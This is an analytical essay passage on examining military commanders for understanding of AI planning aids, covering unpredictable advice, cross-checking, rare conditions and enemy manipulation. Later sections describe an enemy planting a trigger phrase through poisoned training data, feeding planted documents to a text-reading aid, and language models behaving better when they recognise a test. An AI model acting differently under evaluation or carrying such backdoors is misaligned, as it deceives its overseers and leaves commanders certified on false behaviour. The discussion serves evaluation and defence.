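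Reasons still have a practical use, because they help a person predict cases that haven't been tried. Douglas defends this link between explanation and prediction in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*. In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. For example, the calculation that explains a cannonball's path afterwards could have predicted it beforehand. Critics soon objected that people can predict successfully without an adequate explanation, and most philosophers had given up the idea by the late 1960s. Douglas does not want to revive it, and agrees that a falling barometer is a "lousy explanation" of the weather. But she thinks philosophers then separated explanation and prediction too sharply. In her view, the point of a scientific explanation is to help people make new predictions, and an explanation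 that yields none is suspect.

This suggests that a better way to mark each candidate's written reason is to check whether the predictions that follow from it come true. In the jamming item, candidate A wrote that the aid "takes no news as good news". If so, cutting off reports about the bridge should move the bridge up too, and the examiner can ask about that next. Candidate B wrote that the ford is quicker, which implies that the ford should also have been first before the jamming, but it was not. Marking reasons this way would lengthen the exam, but it would catch a candidate who had learned the right phrases from the supplier.

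It would also catch candidates who sincerely overrate what they know because of the illusion of explanatory depth. Ylikoski notes that in Frank Keil's experiments on this illusion, people still judged their knowledge of facts and procedures fairly well. A commander may know exactly how to operate the aid, rightly feel sure of that, and mistake it for knowing why the aid produced a particular ranking.

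### What Sherman did not foresee

In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) consider advice that no commander could have predicted. Their example is the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in the American Civil War. When the campaign stalled, General Ulysses S. Grant proposed to march deep into enemy territory, cut loose from his supply lines and attack the city from behind. His subordinate, General William Tecumseh Sherman, thought the plan reckless and predicted defeat. He followed his orders anyway, and Vicksburg fell.

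Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to propose plans that look as strange to commanders as Grant's did to Sherman. They think the more creative a recommendation is, the less a commander will understand it at the time. Their evidence comes from games. When DeepMind's AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, experts at first dismissed its 37th move in one game as a mistake, but the move turned out to be pivotal.

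If they are right, a commander who could predict every recommendation on a prediction exam could make the same choices without the aid. The aid would then add only speed and perhaps some protection against slips. To add insight, it would sometimes have to recommend something the commander did not expect.

One can work out how often. Let *s* be the share of ordinary recommendations that an officer predicts correctly, *e* the share that are wrong, and *u* the share of cases in which the officer could find the best plan without running the aid. Whenever the officer correctly predicts a recommendation and it is the best plan, the officer has named the best plan unaided. So correct predictions can outnumber the officer's own successes only by the cases in which the aid is wrong:

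*s* ≤ *u* + *e*.

If the aid is right 90% of the time and the officer alone could be right at most 70% of the time, the officer can predict at most 80% of the aid's recommendations. An officer who could predict more than that could beat 70% by choosing whatever they expected the aid to choose. The officer must therefore fail to predict at least 20% of the recommendations, which is the difference between the aid's accuracy and their own.

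The reverse does not hold, of course. An aid that ranked plans at random would surprise everybody and help nobody.

The argument also applies to the exam described earlier, which asks for 40 correct predictions among the 50 cases the aid gets right. In these cases, a candidate who predicts the aid's choice has also named the better of two plans. If the aid were much better than its users at telling good plans from bad ones, competent officers would fail this half of the exam because the aid was good. The 80% pass mark allows for some useful surprises, since a candidate can pass after wrongly predicting up to 10 of the aid's correct choices. A pass mark close to 100% would allow almost none.

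### Knowing an aid's habits without foreseeing its choice

A commander may only need to know which facts a decision aid gives weight to and when it tends to fail, not which choice it will make. For example, a Go player can know that AlphaGo picks the moves it rates most likely to win without being able to predict move 37.

This reply is partly right. People can know what influences a model without being able to predict it. The participants who learned to reverse a hotel-review classifier's answers did so while their predictions stayed near chance. Knowing where a model fails also helps people correct it. If an aid proposes Grant's march, a commander who knows that the aid treats missing reports as good news can ask whether the route includes roads that nobody has scouted, even without having thought of the march.

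It is harder to know when an aid fails if its best advice looks like a mistake. In the invented exam, a panel of experienced officers decides which of the aid's past rankings were mistakes. Sherman would have been a natural choice for that panel. Grant's plan went against the orthodoxy of the time, so the panel might well have rejected it unanimously. If so, the exam would have treated the plan as an error, and candidates would have earned marks for rejecting it even though it took Vicksburg.

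Examiners could avoid this by counting only plans that the unit could not carry out, but a pass would then no longer show whether the commander can tell a bold plan from a foolish one.

It also changes how a commander should interpret a surprise. Suppose the aid is wrong in 100 of 1,000 recommendations. The first officer in the table is a good tactician who has never seen the aid and expects it to choose sensibly. The second has passed the exam and correctly predicts 80% of the aid's rankings, both when the aid is right and when it is wrong.

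| Officer | Share predicted when the aid is right | Share predicted when it is wrong | Surprises | Surprises in which the aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tactician, new to the aid | 90% | 10% | 180 | 90 (50%) |
| Certified officer | 80% | 80% | 200 | 20 (10%) |

An unexpected ranking is a strong warning to a newcomer but not to a certified officer, for whom unexpected rankings are wrong 10% of the time, the same rate as the aid's recommendations overall. The certified officer expects most of the bad rankings and has to reject them on their merits. If the exam taught officers to treat unexpected rankings as errors, they would reject nine good recommendations for every bad one. This is another reason to test the decision separately from the prediction.

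A commander may check a surprising plan for every known weakness of the aid, find none, and still think the plan looks reckless. Hill and Blair say that Sherman went along with such a plan because he knew and trusted Grant, and they conclude that trust has to come from results. But an aid will have few results from surprising plans, because such plans are rare and commanders will turn some of them down. Five successes in a row would be encouraging, but they would happen about 5% of the time even if 45% of such plans fail.

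The gamble at Vicksburg worked, but *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes one that failed. In Herodotus's account, King Croesus asked an oracle whether to attack the Persians and was told that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked, and the empire he destroyed was his own. The oracle's prediction was correct, but Croesus had misunderstood it.

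Hill and Blair doubt that training will help much. They quote a hope that commanders will develop an intuition for when to trust a model, and ask what happens if the machine's ideas are too far beyond human understanding for that. They also cite a 2024 study by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in which leaders in a simulated Taiwan crisis slowed down to question the AI's logic. They propose cross-checking instead of relying on explanations. Several independently developed AI systems would work on the same problem, and a recommendation would reach the commander only if they agreed. Disagreement would call for human scrutiny. The proposal is modeled on artillery practice, in which a battery fires only when independent calculations match.

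Two gun crews working out the same shot are looking for one right answer, but there can be several good plans, and checking for agreement may favour the conventional ones. Suppose three systems each find an unorthodox but excellent plan 30% of the time and otherwise recommend the textbook plan. If they work independently, all three will choose the unorthodox plan in 2.7% of cases (0.3³) and the textbook plan in 34.3% (0.7³). In the other 63% they will disagree, and a human will have to decide. Cross-checking seems a good way to catch glitches, but it would probably have filtered out unorthodox plans like Grant's.

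Time pressure is a real objection to careful questioning during a drone attack, but much less so in a stalled campaign. Hill and Blair want AI to shape decisions at the operational and strategic levels, where a staff usually has hours or days. In that time, the staff could change the facts given to the AI one by one and see which ones the surprising plan depends on. A commander who can interpret the results has some basis for accepting or refusing the plan, even without having foreseen it.

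### Conditions too rare for the exam

All of this assumes that the aid behaves after the exam as it did during it. Suppose some condition makes it behave quite differently, and the condition occurs in one case in 1,000. The chance that a random exam of 40 items includes it at least once is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰ = 3.9%.

An exam would need about 700 items to have an even chance of including the condition and about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. At three minutes an item, 3,000 items take 150 hours. Even if the condition appears in the 40-item exam, a candidate who gets it wrong loses one mark and probably passes. But a headquarters that asks the aid for 50 rankings a day will meet the condition about once every 20 days.

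Examiners can include a rare condition in the exam if they know about it. But a learned aid comes with no list of such conditions, and an automated search for odd behaviour would find only some of them. Even 300 cases without a failure in a supplier's trials would show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%.

Some conditions are rare only because the world has not yet changed. Probasco and colleagues note that models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They also describe a civilian research model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. If trained on images of Houston, it might do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. They add that operators can sometimes, but not always, see performance getting worse. They want developers to test AI aids under varied conditions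 and tell users where the aids do well and badly.

A commander who passed an exam built on cases like Houston would need to pass a new exam, or at least get the provisional certificate described earlier, before using such an aid in Germany.

### When the enemy picks the cases

An exam drawn at random from past cases estimates how well a commander will do if future cases resemble them. An enemy has reason to make them differ. Suppose a commander correctly predicts 90% of ordinary rankings but is always wrong under one unusual condition. If that condition occurs once in 1,000 cases, the commander's overall accuracy is still about 90%. If the enemy learns of this weakness and creates the condition in half of all cases, accuracy falls to 45%.

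The aid that treats silence as safety shows how this could happen. Jamming is one change among many in the exam, but an enemy who knew of the weakness would jam the scouts at whichever crossing it had mined. The enemy could instead feed the scouts false reports, or plant documents for the staff to capture and enter into an aid that reads text. Someone who had tampered with the training data could have trained an aid to respond in a certain way to a particular phrase. A random exam would almost certainly not include that phrase, because it would not appear until the enemy used it.

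The best defence is to have a team play the enemy, search for such weaknesses, and write exam items from what it finds. A pass would then be stronger evidence, but the team can only try the tricks it thinks of. An enemy would also want to steal the collection of cases, because it lists situations where the aid is known to fail. Sharing it widely so that officers could practise would make theft more likely, but keeping it secret would mean certifying officers on weaknesses they had never had the chance to study.

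Cross-checking would help more here than it does with bold plans, because a second aid with different training might not react to the planted phrase, and the disagreement would alert the staff. Cross-checking would help less against false reports, which would mislead both systems.

### An aid that behaves differently in a test

The answer key for a prediction exam is the AI system's output, which the examiners collect by running the system themselves. If the system behaves differently for examiners than it does in ordinary use, the key is wrong. A candidate could then score 100% and be certified on behaviour that the system shows only in tests.

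A planning aid may behave differently in the exam than in real use because exam cases are shorter, or lack timestamps or the half-finished reports that arrive during a battle. A language model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Safety reports that AI laboratories published in 2025 and 2026 describe models that sometimes recognise tests, and sometimes behave better when they do. Those tests looked for dangerous behaviour and did not involve ranking plans, so they show that such a difference is possible, not that a planning aid would have it. An aid that scores plans with a fixed formula is much less likely to have it than one built on a general-purpose language model.

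Examiners could reduce the risk that the aid behaves differently under test by using real cases and taking the answers from its field records. That works for forward simulation but not for counterfactual items, because examiners have to invent the change, and altered cases are the most likely to look artificial. The answers to counterfactual items are therefore the least certain to match the aid's behaviour in use, even though these items best expose a commander who predicts outputs from a correlated cue without understanding what causes them.

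One way around this is to search the records for two real cases that differ in only one or two facts, as researchers have done with patients and employees, but such close pairs will be rare in a headquarters' files. Alternatively, during ordinary work, the staff could change one fact in that morning's real case, write down what they expect the aid to produce, and run it again. In peacetime, though, that case would come from an exercise, and nobody can record how the aid behaves in war until a war happens.
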